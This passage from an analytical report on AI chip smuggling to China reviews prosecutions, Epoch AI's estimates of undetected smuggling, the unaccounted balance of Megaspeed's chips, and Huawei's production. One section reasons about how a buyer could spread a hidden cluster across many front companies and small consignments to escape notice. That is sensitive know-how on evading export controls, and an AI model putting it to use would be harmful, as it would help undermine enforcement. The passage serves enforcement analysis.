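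In the Houston case, financial and shipping records provided most of the history. Some of the money came from companies in China, including at least $1.5 million directly from a Hong Kong logistics firm. Shipping records connected the Houston purchases to China by way of Singapore and Malaysia. The Justice Department seized $50 million in chips and cash from the wider network. The charges against Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong came later and rest on the agents' affidavits. Yuan allegedly helped with the attempt to recover the goods, and Gong allegedly hired the people changing the labels.

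### Payments from the wrong company

Bank and export records revealed more in the case of ALX Solutions, a California company. The Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* accuses Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang of sending tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese Nationals Used US Firm to Illegally Export Chip Tech to China* (2025) reports that investigators found at least 20 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. None of those companies paid ALX, which instead received money from firms in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from a Chinese company in January 2024.

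An export filing lists the receiver and a bank record identifies the payer, so comparing them can expose a front company without a physical inspection. Innocent exporters also ship to freight companies that do not pay for the goods, so the mismatch is suspicious only when combined with the product and the Chinese payer. Few people outside law enforcement can make the comparison. ALX had allegedly been exporting for nearly three years, from October 2022 to July 2025, by the time prosecutors described the mismatch.

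In a Florida case, the buyer's line of business was another clue. Prosecutors allege that Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, was a front that sent 400 A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand between October 2024 and January 2025. The company had never completed a property deal, according to EconoTimes, so its order for hundreds of data-centre chips should have worried a supplier. The Department of Justice (2025) announced four arrests that November. Law enforcement had stopped two further shipments, one of ten supercomputers with H100s and one of 50 H200s.

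### The cases side by side

Much less is public about how some other investigations began. On 1 October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns a technology company near Los Angeles. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) accuses Lui of using false paperwork and third countries to send servers to China. An FBI official said Lui had allegedly sold the servers to the Chinese government.

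Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025, alleging that they had misled suppliers about who would use servers worth $390 million. K. Shanmugam, the country's home affairs minister, said that an anonymous tip had prompted the investigation and that the servers had gone on to Malaysia. Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people in August 2026, alleging that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips had entered China.

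| Case | Value and alleged route | First known clue | How long it had run | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | $2.5 billion; United States and Taiwan to Southeast Asia, then China | A jump in sales, followed by company audits | About 22 months before the hold on shipments | One guilty plea, one plea of not guilty, one defendant at large |
| Singapore | $390 million; Singapore to Malaysia | Anonymous tip | Unclear | Three men charged with fraud |
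| Greg Lui | Over $300 million; third countries to China | Unclear; the FBI investigated | Unclear | Indicted and arrested |
| Hao Global | At least $60 million; Singapore and Malaysia to China | Unclear; a logistics firm's representative led agents to the pallets | About 7 months, or 18 for the wider network | Company and owner pleaded guilty |
| ALX Solutions | Tens of millions of dollars; Singapore and Malaysia to China | Unclear; export and payment records supplied the evidence | Almost three years | Two people charged |
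| Janford Realtor | 400 A100s; Malaysia and Thailand to China | Unclear | About three months | Four people charged |
| Taiwan indictment | 74 servers to China | Unclear | Unclear | Nine people indicted |
| Kuala Lumpur airport | $12.7 million; 72 servers leaving Malaysia | Customs inspection | Officers stopped this shipment | Servers seized in June 2026 |

The Kuala Lumpur case is the only one in the table in which a border check clearly came first, because officers acted before the servers left. A tip may still have told them which cargo to open.

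The American cases are also a skewed sample. American prosecutors can most easily charge people who bought or shipped goods in the United States, and they publish long accounts of what those people did. A ring that bought servers in Taiwan and sold them through Indonesia might never appear in an American court. EconoTimes counts five American cases with 14 defendants, some of whom have pleaded guilty, and reports that a judge excluded key evidence in one case.

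### Investigations that stopped early

The government may have learned of some suspected smuggling without ever bringing charges. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) reports that Commerce Department investigators began passing cases to the FBI because the department was blocking them. International Business Times' *Commerce Investigators Sent Nvidia Cases to FBI After Being Thwarted Within Department* (2026) adds that dozens of investigations went nowhere, according to four anonymous sources. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the allegations "completely false" through a spokesman.

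If the sources are right, the authorities had noticed more than the public cases show. Fifty investigations the size of Hao Global's would cover about 89,000 H100s. Cases also take time to become public. David Rybicki, a defence lawyer whom Gerut interviewed, said that most such investigations take years, so chips smuggled in 2025 could still lead to new indictments in 2028.

Nvidia also had a limited view of its customers. Co-founder Jensen Huang told Congress in December 2026 that the company sells chips to computer makers, which build them into systems for data centres and cloud companies. In his prepared statement, quoted in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026), he said Nvidia had followed the law and had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. After an 11-hour closed interview, Representative Gregory Meeks said Huang had accepted under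 oath that some chips had been diverted to China.

Lawmakers questioned Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, the next day. Meeks concluded that the company had "no real person in charge" of export controls, according to *Nvidia lawyer's comments show no one oversaw export controls, US lawmakers say* (2026). This is a politician's summary of a private interview, and Nvidia can point to the Thai orders it helped to stop. But if Meeks is right, Nvidia was one of the better sources of early warnings and was working well below its potential.

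### From 282,000 alleged to 660,000 estimated

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* estimates the smuggling that nobody caught. It covers chips that physically entered China in 2024 and 2025, and excludes chips abroad that Chinese companies rent. It uses two methods, one starting with chips that allegedly left lawful supply chains and the other with dealers selling them inside China. Every smuggled chip has to leave a lawful supply chain and then reach a user, so the two methods should give roughly the same total.

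In simplified form, the diversion half is

$$T = \frac{r\,(a_1s_1 + a_2s_2 + \dots)}{d}$$

where *a* is the number of H100-equivalents alleged in each case, *s* the share of them that reached China, *r* a discount for inaccurate reports and *d* the detection rate, meaning the share of all smuggling that has come to light. Epoch AI lists cases with about 282,000 H100-equivalents in total. Supermicro accounts for 141,000 of these and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that denies diversion, for another 111,000. So two cases, neither of them proved in full, supply almost 90 per cent of the evidence.

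If three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of those reportedly missing from Megaspeed and all of the remaining 30,000 reached China, the total is 191,000. Epoch AI's typical discount for inaccurate reports is a fifth, which leaves 153,000. If a quarter of all smuggling has come to light, about 610,000 chips were smuggled in all. Epoch AI repeats this calculation many times with random values for each uncertain input and gets a median of 530,000.

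The result depends very heavily on the detection rate, so the table repeats the calculation with different rates. Epoch AI gives the diversion estimate more weight than the resale estimate, so the last column assumes weights of 60 per cent for diversion and 40 per cent for resale, with a resale estimate of 700,000.

| Detection rate | Diversion half alone | Blended with the resale half |
|---|---|---|
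| 10 per cent | 1,530,000 | 1,200,000 |
| 25 per cent | 610,000 | 650,000 |
| 60 per cent | 255,000 | 430,000 |
| 80 per cent | 190,000 | 395,000 |

Epoch AI describes its range for this rate in two ways. The main text gives a 90 per cent interval of 10 to 80 per cent with a median of 25, while a note gives 10 to 60 per cent with a median of 24.5. The note is probably closer to what the simulation used. If the rate follows a lognormal distribution, as the number of dealers does in the same model, the median is the square root of the two ends multiplied together:

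$$\sqrt{10 \times 60} \approx 24.5 \qquad \sqrt{10 \times 80} \approx 28.3$$

The published results do not show which range was used. The diversion half has an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million, a factor of about nine, which either range could produce, depending on how uncertain the other inputs are. The choice of range hardly affects the upper end of the estimate, because both ranges start at 10 per cent.

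A bigger weakness is that nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI based its estimate partly on detection rates of 25 per cent for tax evasion and 33 per cent for corporate fraud. It argues that chip smuggling is easier to detect than many other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes the earlier shipments. The Supermicro case supports this, since one indictment covered two years of sales. But tax authorities can estimate how much evasion they normally miss by auditing a random sample of taxpayers, and nobody has done the equivalent for AI servers.

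The median estimate is that about 500,000 H100-equivalents escaped notice, which is three and a half times the entire alleged Supermicro scheme, or some 280 times Hao Global's. Several more schemes of Supermicro's size seem unlikely to have stayed hidden, given how conspicuous its sales were. Many small schemes are more plausible. In 2024, Wall Street Journal reporters found more than 70 distributors of restricted chips, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell them. If small sellers are harder to catch than large ones, applying a single detection rate to both would scale up the two big cases too much and the small ones too little.

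### Counting the dealers

The resale half avoids the detection rate for smuggling schemes by multiplying the number of dealers by their sales. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. The middle values are about 75 dealers and 1,560 chips, which makes 117,000 chips. Some buyers arrange their own imports without a dealer, so the model divides by the share that goes through the market, typically 82 per cent:

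$$\frac{75 \times 1{,}560}{0.82} \approx 143{,}000 \text{ chips}$$

The upper end of the full simulation is much higher because a few very large dealers can raise the average a lot. Epoch AI widened its range for the number of dealers to between 20 and 200 for 2025 because fewer reporters were counting them by then. It also allowed for larger sales from April to July, when the United States had restricted the H20. The Financial Times found that over $1 billion of smuggled chips were sold in that period, almost $400 million of them through a single seller.

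For the two years combined, the resale half gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI averaged random draws from the two halves to get its final estimate of 660,000, with an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This is closer to the resale median than the weights would suggest, because both distributions have long upper tails and averaging them raises the median.

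Averaging also narrows the interval, which is only justified if the errors in the two halves are mostly separate. Five of the listed cases appear in both halves, but they account for only about 9,200 H100-equivalents, or 3 per cent of the diversion evidence. The Financial Times' $1 billion and the Supermicro case may overlap more, since the newspaper repeatedly found Supermicro servers on sale during the months when prosecutors say the scheme was busiest.

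Epoch AI thinks the true total is almost certainly above 300,000, though its own interval leaves a 5 per cent chance that it is below 290,000. China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from lawful imports and domestic production, so smuggled chips would make up about a fifth of the country's computing capacity at the bottom of the interval, a third at the median and more than half at the top.

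### How independent are the other estimates?

Two earlier estimates are lower but well inside Epoch AI's range. Grunewald and Fist, at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated the number of chips smuggled in 2024. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, used their result as the starting point for a 2025 estimate. The table gives the medians Epoch AI reports.

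| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 | | 159,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| H100-equivalents, both years | | 452,000 | 663,000 |

The three estimates agree fairly well, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because Epoch AI took its 2024 range for the number of dealers, and most of its assumptions about their sales, from CNAS. If CNAS overestimated the typical dealer's sales, all three estimates are too high. Only the diversion half of Epoch AI's estimate adds much independent evidence.

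Much of the remaining disagreement is about which chips were smuggled. Epoch AI's total for the two years is 23 per cent higher than the combined CNAS and ChinaTalk figure when counted in chips, but 47 per cent higher than ChinaTalk's in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were B200s or B300s, which are much faster than the H100. The Supermicro indictment and the Financial Times' reporting support the view that these newer chips made up a large share.

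The newest figure, from Nanos and colleagues, is considerably larger. They wrote in December 2026 that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. At about 1,000 watts each, 1.5 gigawatts would be 1.5 million chips, or about 2.1 million H100-equivalents if the mix of chip models matches Epoch AI's. If the 1.5 gigawatts also includes cooling and the rest of the servers, and these add 50% to the chips' power use, the total falls to 1 million chips, or 1.4 million H100-equivalents.

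Both results are more than twice Epoch AI's median, but the newer figure covers an extra year, in which smuggling seems to have grown. Nanos and colleagues' $11 billion of suspicious server trade in 2026 would buy about 620,000 H100-equivalents at the prices in the Supermicro case, or 310,000 if the customs values include a smuggler's markup of 100 per cent. Adding these amounts to Epoch AI's median gives roughly 1 million to 1.3 million by the end of 2026, not far below the lower conversion of the 1.5 gigawatts. The agreement is encouraging, though the conversions are rough and SemiAnalysis keeps most of the data behind its figure private.

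Nanos and colleagues also believe that re-exports from the United States are the largest source of China's smuggled chips. The prosecutions are consistent with that, but American prosecutors would mostly find cases involving the United States even if another country were a larger source. Trade statistics may not settle the question either, since the Houston network's chips were exported under false descriptions, as adapters and contactor controllers.

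## Can a trail of shipments lead to a large cluster?

Shipment records can show that a company brought tens of thousands of AI chips into a country. But there is no public case yet in which these records alone led anyone to the building that held a large cluster. Even the chips' final country can be uncertain. In Singapore's $390 million fraud case, the minister K. Shanmugam did not know whether "Malaysia was a final destination or from Malaysia it went to somewhere else", according to Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025).

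### A sum from nuclear accounting

Investigators who want to know how many chips are missing can adapt a calculation that nuclear inspectors use for uranium and plutonium. The operator of a plant measures the material in a defined area, records everything that enters and leaves, and measures the stock again some months later. The difference is called material unaccounted for, or MUF:

$$\text{MUF} = (P_B + X - Y) - P_E$$

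Here *P_B* is the stock at the beginning, *X* the material that arrived, *Y* the material that left and *P_E* the stock at the end. The MUF is rarely exactly zero, even if nobody has diverted any material, because instruments are imprecise and some material sticks in pipes and filters. Inspectors therefore check whether the MUF is larger than measurement errors can explain.

For a company that started with no chips, the unaccounted-for balance *U* is

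$$U = A - D - L - F$$

where *A* is recorded arrivals, *D* recorded departures, *L* losses and *F* the chips that inspectors find on site. Chips are in one way easier to account for than uranium, since they come in whole numbers and the servers that hold them have serial numbers. But at a nuclear plant, one operator measures all the terms for the same area and the same dates. For chips, the arrivals may come from customs data for a whole country and the on-site count from a few visits to buildings that the company chose to show. Each term can be wrong in either direction.

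| Term | Error that makes the balance too high | Error that makes it too low |
|---|---|---|
| Arrivals | The same chips counted on entry to two countries | Imports under a vague description |
| Departures | A lawful re-export missing from the investigators' records | Chips declared as exported that never left |
| Losses | Failed chips scrapped without paperwork | Working chips written off as broken |
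| Found on site | A warehouse that nobody visited | Dummy servers, as in the Supermicro case |

An illegal export under a false description is missing from the recorded departures too, but the balance is meant to catch that one.

If the errors are independent and random, their standard errors combine as

$$\sigma_U = \sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_D^2 + \sigma_L^2 + \sigma_F^2}$$

The balance is a small difference between large numbers, so a modest percentage error in one term becomes a large percentage error in the balance. Suppose 136,000 chips arrive, with a standard error of 5 per cent, 86,000 are found, with a standard error of 10 per cent, and there are no departures or losses. The balance is then 50,000 chips with a standard error of about 11,000, or 22 per cent.

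A common statistical standard is to accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and require a 95 per cent chance of detecting a real loss. To meet it, a loss has to be at least about 3.3 standard errors, which here is some 36,000 chips. By that test, 50,000 missing chips would count as a real gap. But the test only covers random errors, and all 50,000 could be in a warehouse that nobody visited.

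### Megaspeed's 50,000 chips

The two large numbers in that example come from a real case, that of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out AI chips housed in other firms' data centres. Epoch AI quotes Bloomberg as reporting that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, and that Nvidia had catalogued servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. According to Thairath Online, a Thai news site, the import figure comes from Malaysian and Indonesian customs data, and more than half the chips were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which has always needed an American licence for export to China.

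No public figures exist for Megaspeed's departures or losses, so the usual estimate of 50,000 missing chips treats both as zero:

$$U = 136{,}000 - 0 - 0 - 86{,}000 = 50{,}000$$

Several innocent explanations could account for some or all of it, and so could smuggling.

| Explanation | How much it could explain | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips were in warehouses that Nvidia had not visited | All of it | A count by serial number |
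| Chips left the country | All of it | Customs declarations and export permits |
| Chips arrived after the count | 17,544, if the total includes imports in November 2025 | The dates of Nvidia's visits |
| Chips entered both Malaysia and Indonesia and were counted twice | Unknown | Matching the two countries' records |
| Chips failed and the company scrapped or returned them | About 4,000, at an assumed failure rate of 3 per cent | Repair and warranty records |

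The November figure comes from *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026), which summarises later Bloomberg reporting from Malaysian trade records. If Nvidia made its count before those chips arrived, timing would explain about 35 per cent of the gap. But if Bloomberg's original total left them out, the number of chips to account for rises to about 67,500 until somebody locates the new chips.

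Even a firm count of missing chips would not be enough to determine how much computing power was missing, because that depends on the models. Epoch AI converts the 50,000 chips to 111,000 H100-equivalents by assuming that 80 per cent were B200s, a Blackwell model. The total would be 50,000 H100-equivalents if they were all older H100s or H200s, and about 126,000 if they were all B200s.

### What Nvidia and Megaspeed answered

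Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It said in a statement that it follows all applicable rules, including American export controls, according to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also republishes news. Nvidia said it had found no evidence of diversion.

Nvidia's more detailed answers changed. In mid-November 2025, according to Stanciuc, it told Bloomberg that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be. In December it said it had found the missing hardware in additional warehouses, but it did not say how many chips were there. Without that number, outsiders cannot recalculate the balance. Nvidia had also told Washington that it had visited eight data-centre operators, and two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. If the 86,000 included chips at those two, the real gap was larger.

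Bloomberg also found that when Nvidia told American officials how many chips its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed, its count was 50,000 too low. It is unclear whether these are the same 50,000 chips. If they are, Nvidia's first answer could have been sincere and still wrong, because an inspector with an incomplete list of sales can find every chip on the list without knowing that others exist.

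Nvidia could easily have an incomplete list, because it sells most of its data-centre chips through intermediaries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*. The article also mentions a gap between the hardware Megaspeed imported and the data-centre capacity it declared. At about 1,000 watts each, the 136,000 chips would have needed about 136 megawatts, plus power for cooling and the rest of the servers. A shortfall in declared capacity would mean some chips were switched off, gone, or in a building Megaspeed had not declared.

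Nvidia says it stopped all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025, although the US government later let it send parts and replacements. The 17,544 chips that arrived five months later were worth about $787 million, which seems far too much for spare parts. A server maker that already had the chips in stock could have supplied them, but no public record shows who did.

### Who owns Megaspeed

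C4ADS found that Megaspeed has a network of beneficial owners (the people who ultimately control a company or profit from it) who may have ties to China. C4ADS does not claim to have shown that the Chinese government or a Chinese company controls Megaspeed.

The company's history makes such ties plausible. Megaspeed began as the Singapore subsidiary of 7Road, a large Chinese gaming company. 7Road sold it to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Megaspeed's founder, Huang Le, also known as Alice Huang. Nvidia's spokesperson said Megaspeed was owned and operated entirely outside China and had no Chinese shareholders. Depending on who owns the offshore company, that statement could be formally true even if Megaspeed has the ties that C4ADS suspects.

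Chinese ownership would give someone a motive to send chips to China, but it is weak evidence of where the chips are. Megaspeed also had a business reason to keep them in Southeast Asia, because it rented computing capacity there to Alibaba. At the time, American rules let Chinese companies rent restricted chips outside China.

### What the governments have established

The US government had noticed Megaspeed well before the press did. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement on 16 November that Commerce had opened an investigation in 2024, after detecting suspicious activity while monitoring for chip diversion. In May 2025, Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales. In June, they visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department later took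 over the criminal investigation. The two departments announced no charges against Megaspeed and promised to act on any crime that "may have occurred".

Trade monitoring may have supplied the first clue here, which would be rare among the known chip cases. But the departments did not explain what they had been monitoring, and they were praising their own work.

Malaysia's trade ministry said in November 2026 that it was working with customs officers to find out whether Megaspeed's chips had left the country. AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026) reports that officials had visited the data centres where Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, was a tenant. The ministry said the visits were routine and denied that they had cleared the company. A year after Bloomberg published the import figures, the government with the best access to the departure records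 had still not published a value for *D*. Malaysia has required a permit to export such chips only since July 2025, so the lack of a permit would not rule out that chips left before then.

The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its Entity List on 23 November (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the order covers seven companies and cites a "significant risk" of diversion, but does not state that any diversion took place. As with the Pakistani trading companies, the listing shows that officials share a suspicion, but it doesn't add a number to the balance.

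A new count would be harder to compare with Nvidia's because the hardware is being moved. Bridge Data Centres removed Megaspeed from its Malaysian buildings in February 2026. A second landlord, DayOne, is ending an 18-megawatt lease, according to *DayOne Cuts Ties With Megaspeed's Malaysian Unit as Nvidia Chip Fallout Widens* (Faisal, 2026). Servers moved between Malaysian buildings don't cross a border, so customs officers have no record of the move.

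The 50,000 figure is therefore a reasonable estimate of how many chips outsiders could not locate in late 2025, but not of how many reached China. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did.

### What 100,000 chips would look like in transit

Suppose a buyer wants a hidden cluster of 100,000 Blackwell chips, housed in 12,500 eight-chip servers. The chips that Megaspeed imported in November 2025 cost about $45,000 each. At that price, a server would cost about $360,000 and the cluster about $4.5 billion. That server price is within the range of average prices that Nanos and colleagues found for servers reaching China from Malaysia and Indonesia. At the lower price implied by the Supermicro case, around $31,000 a chip, the cluster would cost $3.1 billion.

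How many consignments that makes depends on the buyer.

| Servers in each consignment | Consignments | Value of each | A real case of similar size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,500 | $360,000 | The average shipment that C4ADS traced |
| 72 | 174 | $26 million | The cargo seized at Kuala Lumpur's airport in June 2026 |
| 500 | 25 | $180 million | An order that Zheng and two other businessmen allegedly tried to place |

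Weight wouldn't be much of an obstacle, although Nvidia's Jensen Huang once claimed that Blackwell systems were too big to smuggle. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) describes the standard rack, the GB300 NVL72, as two metres tall and over 1,500 kilograms, with 72 chips inside. That is too big to carry in luggage, but freight companies move heavier machines every day. If the buyer chose these racks instead of eight-chip servers, 100,000 chips would fill 1,389 racks, with a total weight of a little over 2,000 tonnes. A cargo plane that carries 100 tonnes could move them in about 20 flights.

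The cluster would be a small part of the world's supply. xAI had about 660,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI equates with roughly 3 per cent of the world's stock. That implies a world stock of about 22 million. If each Blackwell chip counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents, the cluster would have 250,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.1 per cent of that stock. The share would be smaller now because the stock has grown.

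### Libya's order beside it

The Libyan order for 10,000 centrifuges is a fair comparison because it was for a complete enrichment plant. Any figure for its total price is a guess. If SCOPE's $13 million contract paid for about 15 percent of the components, and the average price per component was the same for the rest, the components cost about $87 million in total.

| | 10,000 P2 centrifuges | 100,000 AI chips |
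|---|---|---|
| What the buyer needs | About a million parts of roughly 100 kinds | 12,500 nearly identical servers |
| Rough cost | $87 million | $4.5 billion |
| Weight | 400 tonnes of aluminium for the outer casings alone | Over 2,000 tonnes as complete racks |
| Makers | Workshops in Malaysia, Switzerland, Turkey, South Africa and elsewhere | TSMC for nearly all the leading chips, and a limited number of server companies |
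| Lawful demand for the same item | Almost none for finished P2 parts, a great deal for the raw metal | Very large |
| If a tenth of the goods never arrive | Possibly no working machines, if the missing parts are all of one kind | A cluster with about nine-tenths of the capacity |

The cluster costs about 50 times as much, and its key component comes from one manufacturer, both of which should make it much easier to notice. But finding AI servers in a container isn't incriminating in itself, the way finding P2 centrifuge casings is.

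Tracing all the goods is also less important for centrifuges than for servers. Libya could not complete a P2 centrifuge without its rotor, so investigators who followed only the rotors would have known a good deal about how close the country was to enriching uranium. A cluster has no equivalent part to follow, because each server works on its own and the cluster grows as more arrive. An investigator who misses half the shipments will underestimate the cluster by half.

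### Does size give a cluster away?

Large purchases do attract attention. Supermicro's sales to one Thai customer rose so fast that the company audited it, and Megaspeed became conspicuous as Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. The chance that inspectors catch at least one consignment also rises quickly with the number of consignments. If each has an independent chance *c* of being caught, then for *n* of them

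$$P(\text{at least one caught}) = 1 - (1 - c)^n$$

If each of 174 consignments has a 1 per cent chance of being caught, the chance that at least one is caught is 83 per cent. Splitting the goods into 12,500 single-server consignments doesn't help the buyer avoid detection, because even if the chance fell to 0.1 per cent for each, at least one would almost certainly be caught. In practice the chances aren't independent, because a false description that works once will probably work again, so the true figures are lower.

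But one seized server is a much weaker lead than a seized cargo of 500. Suppose that 50 front companies each buy 250 servers for one cluster over two years. Each would spend about $45 million a year, less than Hao Global is known to have spent in about seven months. A single seizure might expose one company, which supplied 2 per cent of the cluster, but investigators would have no obvious reason to suspect the other 49.

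The lawful trade is also large enough to hide the total. If all the servers went through Malaysia over a year, they would add about $375 million a month to its imports. According to TrendForce, Taiwan's shipments of this equipment to Malaysia rose by $340 million between March and April 2025, and Malaysia had several legitimate reasons to buy more. The cluster would be even harder to see in the American figures, because its servers would be worth about as much as two weeks of Taiwan's 2025 exports to the United States under the three computer codes.

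A buyer using fifty front companies would need owners, bank accounts, freight agents and suppliers for them, and in the known cases the people involved were usually the ones who gave the scheme away. The buyer also can't gather chips indefinitely, because a cluster for a single large training run works best with one model of chip and matching network equipment, and Nvidia replaces its models every year or two.

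Larger purchases are more likely to be noticed, as happened with Supermicro and Megaspeed, but their size helps much less in finding where the chips went. The Supermicro case involved about 80,000 chips, nearly as many as in the hypothetical cluster. Prosecutors had messages, camera footage and a cooperating company, but they did not publicly name a site in China. Bloomberg's sources mentioned several final customers, so there may not have been a single large site to find.

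### From the airport to the building

The last leg of a shipment is hard to follow because the receiver on a shipping record is often a freight company or a distributor. All Eyes on Wagner and C4ADS followed chips to named companies in China, but a company's registered address may be an office with no servers in it. Once the goods clear customs, a lorry can take them anywhere in the country.

A cluster's size makes it easier to find once the chips are switched on, because they draw so much power. At the ratio of power to hardware cost in xAI's Colossus, a $4.5 billion cluster would need about 190 megawatts, slightly more than the 175-megawatt capacity of the substation that inspectors noticed at Iraq's calutron plant. Most buildings couldn't supply that, but a large commercial data-centre company could. DayOne has about 2,300 megawatts of contracted bookings across Southeast Asia, and the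 cluster would equal about 8 per cent of them. Someone who knew roughly how many chips were in Malaysia could draw up a short list of sites with enough power. To choose between them, they would need leases, electricity records, satellite images or somebody who had been inside.

The closest public case to finding a site worked in reverse, from the building back to the maker. In November 2026, Bloomberg reporters read loan documents that Shanghai Shuoyao had submitted to Chinese regulators. The company had offered a GB300 NVL72 rack as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan, about $14 million. The documents listed the rack's serial number and its location, the Yangtze River Delta Project, a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang.

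According to *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026), the reporters then entered the number in a public warranty database, which showed that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte had built the rack. Gigabyte would not say who had first bought it, and how it reached Shanghai remains unclear. The reporters therefore knew who had made the rack and which building it was in, but had identified none of the shipments in between.

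The loan papers are good evidence of the hardware's location, because a borrower who invents collateral risks being caught by the lender, but they are weaker evidence of how much hardware is there. A second company, Shanghai Kezhan, described a server with GB200 chips at the same site and listed 32 servers with H200s. If the H200 servers held eight chips each and the GB200 machine was a full rack, the two companies' papers describe about 400 chips in total, though the site may hold more. At the price Megaspeed paid, one rack costs about $3.2 million, so Shuoyao's $14 million loan suggests that it had pledged other equipment or paid far above the normal price.

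Even 400 chips would be less than 1 per cent of the 50,000 that outsiders could not locate at Megaspeed, and no public evidence shows that they came from the same stock. Shuoyao calls its dealings with Megaspeed "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation". According to Epoch AI, press reports suggest that Megaspeed bought directly from Nvidia and from the server maker Aivres, so a Gigabyte rack would have had to come either from a supplier that those reports missed or from another buyer.

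## Which large clusters would leave little or no import trail?

A cluster leaves no record of imported AI chips if its owner buys chips from a domestic manufacturer. If the user rents chips abroad, there is no import record in the user's own country. Chips imported openly, perhaps years ago, do leave a record, but it doesn't show how they are used now. China has substantial computing capacity from all three sources, but its known sites are all much smaller than the world's largest AI data centre, and many of its domestic chips contain imported parts.

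That data centre is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that the site had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and 946 megawatts of power for its computers in August 2026.

### Huawei's chips and their imported memory

Huawei is China's largest designer of AI chips, which it calls Ascend. Epoch AI expects it to produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's output for the year would be a little under 4 per cent of Nvidia's, and too small to fill Colossus 2. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, also estimated about 4 per cent for 2026, on the generous assumption that Huawei would make 2 million chips.

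Chinese companies can't yet make enough of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips usually need, so Epoch AI thinks Huawei is using several sources.

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Likely source of the memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that a Chinese company can make |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |
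| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | A stockpile from 2024, and memory smuggled in 2025 |

By this estimate, about a third of the chips and roughly 40 per cent of their computing capacity depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

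Memory is a scarce part for Huawei's production line, as the rotor was for the P2 centrifuge, though a finished cluster has no such part. An investigator who could trace the smuggled memory would learn roughly how many extra chips Huawei could complete, but not which data centre received them.

The factories also need lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and China is unlikely to make its own advanced ones before 2030. One machine can work for many years, so its import record may be much older than the cluster. Domestic production leaves import records for materials and tools rather than for the finished product, as it did when Iraqi workshops finished the iron cores for the country's calutrons.

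### The dies that TSMC made for Huawei

TSMC made the logic dies (the silicon that does the arithmetic) in some of Huawei's chips, although American sanctions barred the two companies from working together. TechSpot cites a Reuters report that Huawei gave its design to Sophgo, a Chinese chip company, which presented it to TSMC as its own. The research firm TechInsights discovered TSMC's work when it took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments* reports that TSMC then stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied any direct business links with Huawei.

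The researcher Lennart Heim estimates that TSMC made almost 3 million dies of this design. Government officials told a Washington think tank that the figure was more than 2 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts Huawei's sales as about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs, with one die each, and 650,000 Ascend 910Cs, with two. Those chips needed about 1.9 million dies, so TSMC could in principle have supplied all of them.

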